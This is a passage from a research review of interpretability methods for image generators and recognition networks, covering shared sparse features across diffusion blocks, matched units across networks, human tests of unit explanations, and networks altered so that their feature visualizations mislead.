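‖z̄_b − z̄_mid‖²

where z̄_b is the average sparse code of block b and z̄_mid that of the bottleneck. This alignment term makes it costly for a feature to be common in one block and rare in another. Yet it does not require the feature to mean the same thing in both. A feature that was active on horses at the bottleneck and on brickwork in up.0.1 would incur no penalty if its average strength was the same. Lei and Yao tested versions without the adapters and without the time corrections, but not one without the alignment term. So the fact that several blocks use a feature could partly be a product of training.

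A useful control would be to randomly rotate one block's activations before training the dictionary. This would destroy any natural match between that block's directions and those of the other blocks, and the adapter could undo only a small part of the rotation. Any remaining sharing would have to come from the training method.

Even a truly shared direction need not have the same effect everywhere. Lei and Yao's own derivation makes this explicit. If D_j is the direction of feature j, then adding a small amount of it at block b and step t changes the noise estimate in proportion to

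σ_b · J_{b,t} · D_j

Here σ_b is the typical size of the block's updates, and J_{b,t} describes how the rest of the U-Net responds to small changes in the block's output. D_j is the same for every block but J varies, so the feature might add a horse's outline after one block and a brown tint after another. To test this, one could add the same direction at each block in turn and compare the pictures.

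### How concept activity moves between blocks

Lei and Yao used pairs of prompts that differ only in one concept to identify that concept's features. In each block, they kept the ten features whose share of total activity rose most when the concept was present. They measured how these features' activity was divided among the four blocks at each denoising step. For most concepts, down.2.1 had the largest share, but its share generally fell as denoising progressed, while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew.

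Shares can be misleading here because a block's share can rise even when its own activity stays the same. Suppose the activity in the four blocks is 6, 1, 1 and 2 at an early step, and only the first value changes, falling to 3. The first block's share drops from 60% to 43%, and the last block's rises from 20% to 29%. In SharedSAE, the activations of these features in down.2.1 do decline, and that decline could account for part of the shift.

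Individual features give more direct evidence of a change. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, Lei and Yao show features of down.2.1 that start strong and fade, and features of up.0.1 that strengthen later. The alignment term can't easily explain this, because it pushes the blocks towards the same code. The corrections for step and block might contribute, since they can change a feature's strength from step to step even if the network's activations stay the same. Training keeps the block-specific correction small, but measuring its effect would require holding it constant.

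Lei and Yao describe this pattern as a handoff between blocks. It is better evidence that one feature follows another than that the network reuses a feature, because the fading and rising features are different dictionary entries. It doesn't show that the first feature causes the second, which one could test by suppressing the early "horse" feature in down.2.1 and checking whether the later one still appears. The five strongest features for a concept in down.2.1 also change over time, and their average overlap with those at the first step falls from 0.746 to 0.485. The network seems to keep some of a concept's features and replace others.

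The clearest case of reuse is across images. At the bottleneck, feature 6223 is among the ten main features for cats, dogs and horses, and its average activity on the other concepts is ten to a hundred times lower. It is active on the animal's body in different poses, so it may represent something like "four-legged body". This shows how related concepts can share a feature, but it is a single example from one block.

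All these observations have two further limits. The reconstruction misses about 40% of the variance, which may contain other information about horses, so the observed movement between blocks applies only to the part of the concept that this dictionary captures. The selection of features also depends on the random noise from which the pictures start. When Lei and Yao repeated the selection with different noise, the two lists of ten features had an average overlap of 0.525, or about seven features in common. For the separate one-step dictionaries, the average overlap was 0.737, or between eight and nine features. Lei and Yao therefore average over several starting points.

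### Erasure as a causal test

To test whether the selected features affect the picture, Lei and Yao subtracted them from the block's output throughout denoising. They used 139 prompts for which an automatic detector had found nudity in SDXL's pictures. With the features subtracted, the detector flagged only one picture, because of a bare foot. The same method removed most of 16 other concepts, including horses and trains.

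These results establish a causal effect, but the intervention is stronger than ablation. For a feature with strength z and direction D, ablation would subtract zD. Lei and Yao subtract up to about 10zD for objects and 5zD for nudity, with smaller weights for lower-ranked features and a limit on the total change. If the full factor of 10 applies, the feature's contribution goes from zD to −9zD. The autoencoder never produces negative strengths, so this may put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach. The experiment shows that pushing against these directions prevents the concept from appearing, but it doesn't show that the network would fail to draw a horse if the features were merely absent. Subtracting the same number of unrelated features with equal force would show how specific the effect is.

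Erasing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced a person with a similar outline or in the same place. This fits the other evidence that the layout forms early and persists, and suggests that the selected features affect what the object is more than where it is. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green remained in the background, so the colour must have been represented at least partly outside the features they removed.

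Styles were harder to remove. Increasing the number of features per block from 10 to 50 weakened styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour but did not eliminate them. This is partly because the selection rule excludes features that are active in more than 90% of cases. The rule is meant to avoid general-purpose features, but it can also exclude features for lighting or colour across a whole scene.

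### Separating new information from what persists

A diffusion model passes only the partly denoised picture from one step to the next, not its activations. If the picture changes little, the same weights will produce similar activations again. A feature that is active at 50 consecutive steps is therefore not necessarily strong evidence of reuse. It may show only that the horse is still in the picture, not which step determined that there would be one.

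Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove this predictable part before they train a dictionary. They record the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step process. If a_i is the list of activations at point i, they fit a matrix W_i and an offset b_i that predict it from the previous list, and keep only the remainder:

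r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Suppose a horse signal first appears at the third point with a strength of 8 and then halves each time, giving raw values of 0, 0, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If we predict each value as half of the previous one and subtract that prediction, the remainders are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0. A dictionary trained on the raw values has to represent four active points, while one trained on the remainders has to represent only the point where the horse signal first appears. In the real network, the linear prediction explains about 67% of the variance at later points.

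The method, called ReSAE, trains one dictionary of 3,840 features on the first activations and the five remainders together, so each feature is a pattern over the whole process. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the squared change falls between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on raw activations. Much of this difference depends on measuring change with the same linear predictions that ReSAE uses in training. When change is measured by subtracting each activation from the next, the figures are 59% for ReSAE and 37% for the dictionary trained on raw activations.

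Yeung and colleagues therefore tested the features on changes whose timing they knew. They switched prompts while generating a picture, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four points. They then took the five features that changed most and estimated the time of the switch from when those features usually change. With ReSAE, the estimates were right in 60% of 1,160 cases. With the raw dictionary, almost every switch was assigned to the first interval, so only 25% were right, which is no better than chance. A classifier trained on the features was right in 45% of cases for ReSAE and 35% for a single dictionary shared by all steps. It reached 63% with separate dictionaries for each interval, but those can't be used to follow one feature through time.

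No one dictionary is therefore best for every question. ReSAE explains more of what is new at each point (0.31 of the variance, against 0.18 for the raw dictionary) but less of the activations as a whole (0.47 against 0.58). SharedSAE describes what is present at each step, so it can show that a concept persists, while ReSAE is better for showing when it first appears. Neither can establish that the network itself treats a feature at two steps as the same thing, because the design of each dictionary links the steps. Yeung and colleagues studied one block and did not settle the causal role of individual features.

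### Diffusion transformers

In the usual diffusion transformer, every block works on the same grid of patches and adds its update to one residual stream. Directions from different blocks therefore lie in the same space, so comparing them is more plausible than in a U-Net. This design also has no long skip connections around a bottleneck, although the residual stream still carries information past every block.

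In models such as FLUX.1, where words and image patches share attention layers, *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) maps where concepts appear in an image. It adds a list of numbers for each concept, such as "sky". In the attention layers, information passes from the image patches to these lists but not back, so the picture stays the same. The similarity between a concept's output and each patch's output then shows where the concept is. These maps were sharper than maps made from attention weights, and they also work for concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. Like other maps, they are correlational evidence, and they only cover concepts that a researcher names.

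Dictionaries don't need such a list. Surkov and colleagues trained one with 12,288 features on layer 18 of Flux-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, because their earlier tests had shown that this layer strongly affects the picture. They used its features to change pictures that Flux-schnell made in four steps and that a related model, Flux-dev, made in 25. They got high-quality results by adding a feature's direction both after layer 18 and after every later layer. This suggests that a direction can keep a similar effect across many layers, as one might expect if the layers share a residual stream. But the evidence consists of selected pictures, and adding the direction after one later layer at a time would test this more clearly.

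To handle changes over time, TIDE, a method by Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, trains one dictionary on all denoising steps of a diffusion transformer and adjusts the autoencoder's input to the current step. Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with a dictionary of this type on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images of a given ImageNet class. They switched the class at one of three points and trained classifiers to identify when the switch happened from the five most informative features. Accuracy was 62% with ReSAE and 54% with the TIDE-style dictionary, compared with 33% for guessing. An earlier switch also produces a larger change, and when the researchers removed this clue, the two methods did equally well with five features, but ReSAE still did better when the classifier could use all the features.

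A larger study of transformers casts doubt on reconstruction error as a measure of a dictionary's quality. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on five layers of two one-step models, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features, likely because a few very large activations account for most of the variance. If one unit varies by hundreds and the others by about one, a dictionary can score almost perfectly by reconstructing that unit alone. SharedSAE's lower unexplained variance is therefore weak evidence that it captures concepts better than separate dictionaries do.

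Xu and colleagues also tested whether a single feature is enough to make a requested change, such as turning a dress red. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly and averaged their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, compares pictures with text. They picked the feature whose average best matched the difference between the embeddings of "red dress" and "dress", and added its direction to the patches that show the dress. For comparison, they used the full difference in activations between a picture made from the original prompt and one made from the new prompt.

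In 1,000 such tasks, the single feature achieved on average 79% of the reference's improvement on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro-1-PixArt, and the best dictionary reached 86%. The dictionaries from SANA-Sprint also worked on SANA, the model SANA-Sprint was derived from, where the average was 82%. These figures somewhat overstate the features' success, because Xu and colleagues chose the strength that worked best for each task, which would make even a random direction appear somewhat effective. They also found that edits that matched the request better did not reliably change the rest of the picture less. The patches that activate a feature help show what it detects, but its effect on the picture also depends on how later layers respond to its direction.

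## Units that generators and recognition networks have in common

A sparse feature may recur across the blocks of one generator because the blocks were trained together. Separately trained networks share no weights, so if the same unit turns up in several of them, there must be another cause, perhaps their data or the structure of pictures in general. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for such units in eight networks. Three were GANs: BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. The other five were recognition networks. One ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet labels, and another learned from captions as part of CLIP. Two versions of DINO learned without labels, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches of a picture.

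### Matching units by correlation

Unlike dissection, this method compares units only with each other, so it can find concepts that are on nobody's list:

1. Generate 1,600 pictures with a GAN and record the activation map of every unit while it draws them.
2. Pass the same pictures through a recognition network and record its maps too.
3. For every pair of units, one from each network, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger and calculate the correlation over all positions in all pictures.
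4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.

If g and d are the two units' activations at one position, with means ḡ and d̄, the correlation is

r = Σ (g − ḡ)(d − d̄) / √( Σ (g − ḡ)² · Σ (d − d̄)² )

Take one picture with four positions, where a dog's nose covers the first two:

| Unit | Activations | Correlation with the generator's unit |
|---|---|---|
| generator's unit | 4, 4, 0, 0 | – |
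| recognition unit A | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 0.94 |
| recognition unit B | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 0.58 |
| recognition unit C | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0 |

Unit A gets a high score even though its values are on a different scale. The last step of the procedure is needed because every unit has a closest match, even if it is a poor one. A generator unit that resembles nothing in the recognition network might still have A as its closest match, but A would match other generator units better, so the procedure would discard the pair.

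To find units common to all the networks, the researchers kept the generator units that had a partner in every recognition network, then grouped those with similar maps. This typically left around 50 concepts for a set of pictures. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, along with contours, shading and skin tone.

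The recognition units in a group don't have to resemble each other. If two of them each correlate at 0.7 with the same generator unit, the correlation between them can be anywhere from about 0 to 1. A group therefore shows that each recognition network shares something with the generator, but not necessarily the same thing.

### Editing pictures through matched units

The pairs can also be used to edit pictures. The researchers altered the generator's maps for the matched units, for example by shifting them sideways, enlarging them or setting one to its lowest value. They then adjusted the random numbers at the generator's input over 500 small steps to bring its maps close to the altered ones. Setting one or two maps to their lowest values emptied a glass of beer and removed the food from a plate.

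They also took target maps from DINO, a recognition network. They recorded the maps of its matched units for a photograph of a dog, then searched for inputs that made a StyleGAN2 trained on cats produce similar maps. The result was a cat in the dog's pose. This is good evidence that the matched units also correspond on images that weren't used to match them, because the cat generator supplied no dogs for the matching.

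The edits are weaker evidence that the generator's matched unit draws the beer, because the search changes the input, which may also change every other unit. Bau and colleagues set unit values directly to edit the doors in the church generator's images. *Rosetta Neurons* reports that doing this in large GANs that draw many kinds of things caused visible faults, so it makes its edits through the input instead.

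### What else could make two units match?

All the networks processed pictures that the GAN had made, so anything the GAN leaves out, such as people in the church generator's pictures, cannot produce a match, and anything it draws oddly might produce a false one. A follow-up by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested how much this matters by matching two recognition networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on photographs and once on generated pictures. With 25,000 pictures or more, the generated ones gave about 93% as many matches as the photographs. The two sets of matches had an overlap of roughly 0.8, measured like an IoU, which means that about 86 of every 100 matches on photographs also appeared on generated pictures. The choice of pictures has a modest effect, at least for these two networks.

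Chance alone doesn't explain the matches. The follow-up study checked whether the method would find matches between almost any two networks, because pictures are full of edges and patches of colour and a large network has many units to choose from. Running the same procedure on networks with random weights produced few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with network size. When the researchers instead shuffled the positions in one trained network's maps, so that each value was compared with the wrong place, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

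These controls don't rule out matches caused by simple properties such as brightness or position. Shuffling destroys every link between a unit and the picture, including links to brightness or to height in the frame. Two units that both respond to bright areas near the top would therefore match before the shuffle and stop matching after it, just as two sky units would. One could distinguish these cases by subtracting from each map whatever brightness, simple edges and position can predict, then repeating the matching. The problem appears in the original study, where a matched pair of units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO was active where the tongue would normally be in one picture of a dog, although the tongue was not visible.

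All the networks in the 2023 study except CLIP and the StyleGAN2 models were trained on ImageNet, so some common units may reflect what that collection contains. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that certain concepts are inherent in the natural world. CLIP gives this some support because it learned from captioned pictures on the web, but those pictures may resemble ImageNet's, since photographers tend to centre their subjects and photograph the same sorts of things.

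Finally, two units can be active in the same places but have different effects. A generator's nose unit might make later layers draw a nose, while the matching unit in a classifier might count as evidence for one breed of dog. To compare these effects, one could remove both units in many matched pairs and check whether noses disappear from the generated pictures and whether the classifier gets worse at labels that depend on noses. Neither study does this systematically, so the evidence for common units is mainly correlational.

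The matches are relevant to the dispute over whether single units are natural parts of a network. If concepts lay along arbitrary directions, two separately trained networks would be unlikely to each represent the same concept with a single unit. The matches therefore suggest that, for at least some concepts, training favours the matched units over other directions.

### Shared units in larger networks

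The 2023 method did not work on diffusion models. The 2023 paper suggests that the noisy picture entering each denoising step may determine the result more than any unit does. The follow-up succeeded with diffusion transformers that draw a picture in one step, which fits this explanation. But it also used 50,000 pictures and considered only transformer units that have their own non-linear step, and any of these changes might have helped.

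Dravid, Bahri and colleagues compared these generators with three families of recognition networks, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, at sizes from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They used a stricter rule, which keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's single closest match. The number of shared units R grew with the number of units N roughly as

R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

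The networks range from about 40,000 to 600,000 units. With α = 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many shared units, so the shared fraction is about a third as large.

They explain this with a model based on superposition. It ranks concepts by importance, so that the concept in place r is worth r^−β to the network, with β above 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single unit isolates that concept. The network then chooses the values of s_r that

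maximise Σ r^−β · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, making an already clean unit cleaner brings less and less benefit, and under the second condition the number of units limits the total amount of isolation. The best solution is s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for concepts up to some rank r₀, and zero for all less important ones. Since r₀ grows as N^(1/β), so does the number of concepts clean enough to match across networks. With β = 2, a network with four times as many units has twice as many such concepts.

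The model also predicts that shared units become cleaner in larger networks while the rest become more mixed. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, the 20 pictures that most activate each unit and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of "yes" answers rose with network size for shared units and fell for the others. The researchers acknowledge that these answers depend on how broad a feature can be and still count as one, which is also the difficulty with the V shape in InceptionV1.

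The growth law fits this account but doesn't establish superposition, because the model assumes that there are more concepts than units. The shared fraction could also fall if larger networks divide concepts in different ways. For example, one network might replace a single dog unit with four units for different breeds, while another divides dogs differently. The one-to-one rule would then leave many of these units without a partner, even if each had a clear meaning. The trend also isn't universal, since DINOv3, whose training adds constraints on the intermediate layers, shows no clear growth in shared units.

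Networks may also share concepts that are encoded in combinations of units, which pairwise matching misses. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by fitting one dictionary to several vision networks together, so researchers can match a single unit in one network to a mixture of units in another. But the joint training may itself produce some of the sharing, a problem that SharedSAE also has for the blocks of SDXL. A more convincing test would be to change a joint feature in each network separately and see whether the effects agree.

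### Finding corresponding points with a generator's activations

A different way to compare the two kinds of network is to give a generator a recognition task. To turn a dog into a cat without changing its pose, a diffusion model presumably needs to represent where the dog's eyes are and where a cat's would go. In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested whether its activations can be used to find such pairs of points in real photographs. Their method, DIFT, works as follows:

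1. Add noise to both photographs, as in one step of diffusion training, because the network expects noisy pictures.
2. Run the denoising network once on each and record the activations of one layer. Repeat this with different noise and average the results.
3. Take the list of activations at the chosen point, such as the left eye of one cat, and find the position in the other photograph whose list points in the most similar direction.

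The method trains no probe, so it can find only what the activations already contain in an easily comparable form. The researchers tested it on SPair-71k, a benchmark with 12,234 test pairs in 18 categories. A predicted point counts as correct if it is no farther from the true point than a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object.

| Source of the activations | Training pictures | Points correct, average per image |
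|---|---|---|
| DINO | ImageNet, without labels | 33.9% |
| ADM, a diffusion model | ImageNet, without labels | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | LAION, with captions | 38.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION, with captions | 52.9% |
| *SCorrSAN, trained on matching points* | | 55.3% |

The comparison between ADM and DINO is the most informative because both learned from the same pictures without labels. The training data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between them, though the networks also differ in design. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because a diffusion model has to reconstruct every part of the picture, whereas DINO and OpenCLIP learn by comparing whole images.

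The researchers chose the layer and amount of noise that scored best on SPair-71k, which favours all the untrained methods on that benchmark. But with the same settings on another benchmark, PF-WILLOW, Stable Diffusion scored 81.2%, compared with 61.3% for OpenCLIP and 80.0% for the best supervised method, so its advantage doesn't come only from tuning. On people in SPair-71k, however, OpenCLIP did better, finding 51.8% of the points compared with Stable Diffusion's 41.4%. All these baselines date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores can't be used to rank today's networks.

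More noise and an earlier layer gave better matches by meaning but worse matches of fine detail. This agrees with the earlier evidence that layout forms before texture. But DIFT, like a probe, doesn't show that the generator uses these correspondences when it produces an image.

### Classifying pictures with a generator

A text-to-image model can also choose a label. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. They add noise to a picture x, let the model remove it under the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", and measure how far the result x̃ is from the original. They repeat this for every possible label and several amounts of noise, and choose the label y with the smallest average error:

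label = the y that minimises the average of w_t · ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here w_t is the weight for noise level t. The error approximates how improbable the picture is under each prompt, so if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the smallest error indicates the most probable label. A third model, Parti, generates pictures piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and directly computes the picture's probability under each prompt.

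The researchers studied unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and a dog with the surface texture of a clock. For this last kind, shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. Human observers average 96%. The table also gives accuracy over 17 sets of unusual pictures, and error consistency, which measures whether a network fails on the same pictures as people (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

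| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

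The generators' shape bias may come partly from the noise used in training, and not only from learning to draw objects. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides outlines, and adding it to an ordinary classifier raised the shape bias from 21% to 78% (last row), while accuracy fell. A network can therefore have a strong shape bias without being able to draw or getting better at recognition. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Parti doesn't use denoising and still reaches 92%. The measure also depends partly on how researchers obtain an answer, since CLIP's shape bias drops by 23 points when they use more prompts (the two CLIP rows).

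All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also had trouble drawing a dog upside down on request. This suggests that what a generator struggles to draw may predict what it struggles to recognise, though this is only one example. Recognising objects with a generator is far too slow for practical use, since it needs at least one prediction for every label.

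These comparisons involve networks that differ in size, data and design as well as in purpose. To vary the purpose alone, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained one type of network, a joint energy-based model, with different mixtures of two goals. Its scores for the possible labels serve both to classify a picture and to estimate how probable the picture itself is. Training maximises

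α · (fit to the pictures) + (1 − α) · (fit to the labels)

with a correction that keeps the two terms at a similar scale. On six comparisons with human vision, including shape bias, gloss and similarity judgements, neither a purely generative nor a purely label-based network was ever the best match.

An intermediate value of α came first on all six tests, but nine of the 11 values lie between the extremes, so this would happen about 30% of the time even if α had no effect. The best values often cluster around 0.5, which is better evidence of an effect. The study also cites work in which blurring a label-trained network's input partly reproduced the generators' apparent advantage, consistent with the noise experiment. Together, these results make it doubtful that learning to generate alone explains why a network's vision resembles a person's.

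There is now stronger evidence on the separate question of whether it makes the network useful for vision. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) presents Vision Banana, a version of the image generator Nano Banana Pro trained further on its original data and a small amount of data from vision tasks. It gives every answer as a picture, such as a coloured depth map. Its developers report that it beats or rivals specialised systems, including Segment Anything 3 at outlining objects and the Depth Anything series at estimating distances. Vision Banana performs these tasks itself, whereas DIFT required researchers to extract activations from a chosen layer.

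The generator needed little extra data, which suggests that it already had much of the necessary information, as the depth probes on Stable Diffusion also indicated. Measuring how much would require comparing it with a network of similar size that had the same extra training but had never learned to generate images. Even if the generator did much better, we would not know whether it solves these tasks with the units it uses to generate images or with new ones that the extra training produced.

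## Do explanations of units pass controlled tests?

Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether one visual feature explained the pictures that most activate a unit, and Cammarata judged the units of his retrained InceptionV1 himself. Both methods depend on finding a common theme in a set of pictures, which is possible for many sets with some imagination. A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict how the unit will respond to new pictures.

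### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, built such a test for the original InceptionV1. Each trial goes as follows:

1. The participant sees nine reference pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine at the opposite end of its range. They are either photographs or synthetic pictures made by feature visualization.
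2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from the top of the unit's range and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the one that should activate the unit more, states how confident they are, and then learns the right answer.

Participants who saw no reference pictures scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The table shows the share of correct answers with reference pictures, for ten people in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

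| Reference pictures | Photographs | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| one strong, second experiment | 73% | about 65% |

Lucky guesses inflate these scores. If people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, they are right in k + (1 − k)/2 of all trials. A score of 92% then means they knew the answer 84% of the time, and 82% means they knew it 64% of the time.

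Ordinary photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did in this task, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. The reference photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test pictures are photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural pictures.

They also tested the common suspicion that published visualizations look convincing only because researchers pick the best ones. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. Experts did no better than lay people.

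A participant can pass this test without knowing what the unit represents. For some difficult units, Borowski and colleagues were surprised that participants had chosen correctly and could not explain why they had. The test also doesn't distinguish a unit with one meaning from a unit with two. For 4e:55, the cat-and-car unit, a participant would be correct to pick another cat whether the unit represents only cats or both cats and cars.

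### Newer networks were no easier to predict

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task online for nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 convolutional design with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, but two CLIP networks were trained on 400 million pictures from the web. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks.

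With photographs as references, people predicted the units correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on InceptionV1, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The differences were small, and most were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to how well people could predict their units.

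With synthetic pictures, scores tended to fall as the networks became more accurate. This may be partly because engineers had developed the visualization method mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network, but not all of its design choices, and they made no synthetic pictures for the transformers.

All these trials used the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. For two of the networks, a ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers kept the same reference pictures but repeated the test with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but even there scores fell sharply with photographs as references and came close to chance with synthetic ones. The units that were easiest to predict at the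 extremes did not reliably remain the easiest with less extreme photographs.

Given this result, people who label a unit a "tree unit" may have learned what produces its few highest activations without learning what it does most of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the extreme photographs might form a separate group, which would make the harder test unfair, but found that activations taper off smoothly. But what a unit responds to can change even when its activations taper smoothly, since La Rosa and colleagues found that lower ranges of activation match different concepts.

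### Can better architectures still make units clearer?

Cammarata claimed in October 2026 that better architectures make units clearer. That work measured different things on different networks, so these results do not necessarily contradict the claim, though they seem to.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared existing networks that differ in several respects at once, while Cammarata kept the size and data of InceptionV1 and changed the architecture. His improvements could make InceptionV1's late layers clearer even if a ConvNeXt is no clearer than the original InceptionV1. His figure of 99–100% also applies only to the last layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers. This alone probably does not explain the gap, because in most of their networks a unit's depth had little to do with how predictable it was. (The two CLIP networks were exceptions, with clearer units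 in later layers.)

The standards differ even more. An online participant sees 18 pictures and must make a prediction that can be wrong, while Cammarata can study a unit for as long as he likes and decides for himself whether it has one main meaning. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he recommends asking how one would describe a unit "if I couldn't use groups of nouns at all". This may reveal a pose or outline that a quick look would miss, but it also makes it easier to find some description that fits, which is the looseness Neel Nanda complained about.

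Some descriptions of units can be checked without relying on personal judgment, unlike the claim that a photograph of a pool table contains a V shape. Cammarata found a unit in a language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random strings in web addresses. The strings were text encoded in Base64, and when he decoded them, they contained "pr" words. Decoding has a definite result, so it could have shown that the description was wrong.

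Both claims could therefore be true. One network could have units with a single abstract meaning that most people fail to notice, and another could have mixed units whose extreme pictures are easy to predict. To compare the claims, researchers could run the two-photograph task on the original and the retrained InceptionV1, using the same layers and photographs from the 99th percentile. Half the participants could get Cammarata's written descriptions instead of reference pictures. If his descriptions are right, those participants should do well on both kinds of photograph.

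Evidence from language models suggests that architecture can affect how easily people can interpret units. Changing the non-linear step in one type of layer raised the share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, without making the models perform worse. But the change may also have made some concepts harder to find by shrinking their activations, which a later normalization step then restored.

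Newer vision models have not generally had sparse features that are easier to interpret, either. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and asked people to predict where a feature would be active in a new picture, or to describe what it represents. In 13,400 answers from 377 participants, features from DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently harder to interpret than features from two transformers trained on labels. The researchers did not find that greater capability made features harder to interpret.

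Such comparisons are still rare. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that researchers studying vision networks have put nearly all their effort into building and comparing interpretability methods, and little into measuring whether the networks are becoming more interpretable.

### A visualization that shows the wrong object

In the two-photograph task, synthetic pictures give people useful but limited information about a unit's extreme responses. They can also be completely misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut.

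They started with the network's feather unit F and doughnut unit D. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture made by feature visualization. This is easy, because feature visualization starts from noise and its pictures look unlike photographs at every step. Three more units combine the signals:

```
B = ReLU(D − k · E)
C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))
A = B + C
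```

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Visualizing A therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers when given photographs.

The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer and could swap the visualizations freely. With a small modification, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was right 99.5% of the time.

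A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic pictures usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 with offsets so negative that they stayed at zero for all natural pictures and became active only at the levels synthetic pictures produce. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

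These networks were built to deceive, so they do not show that ordinary visualizations are wrong. They matter most for audits, because a company could in principle keep a regulator who relies on visualizations from learning what its network detects. The researchers do not know whether this will become a realistic threat. Adding photographs would not fully solve the problem, because other researchers have shown that explanations using photographs can be manipulated too.

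### Do ordinary networks process visualizations normally?

An unaltered network has no unit that separates photographs from synthetic pictures on purpose, but it might still process them differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the last layer of the original InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. In each earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of pictures, and calculated

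(s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other)

Here s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, s_other is the similarity between photographs of different classes, and s_vis is the similarity between a photograph and a visualization of its class. The result is 1 if a visualization of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

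The result stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural pictures.

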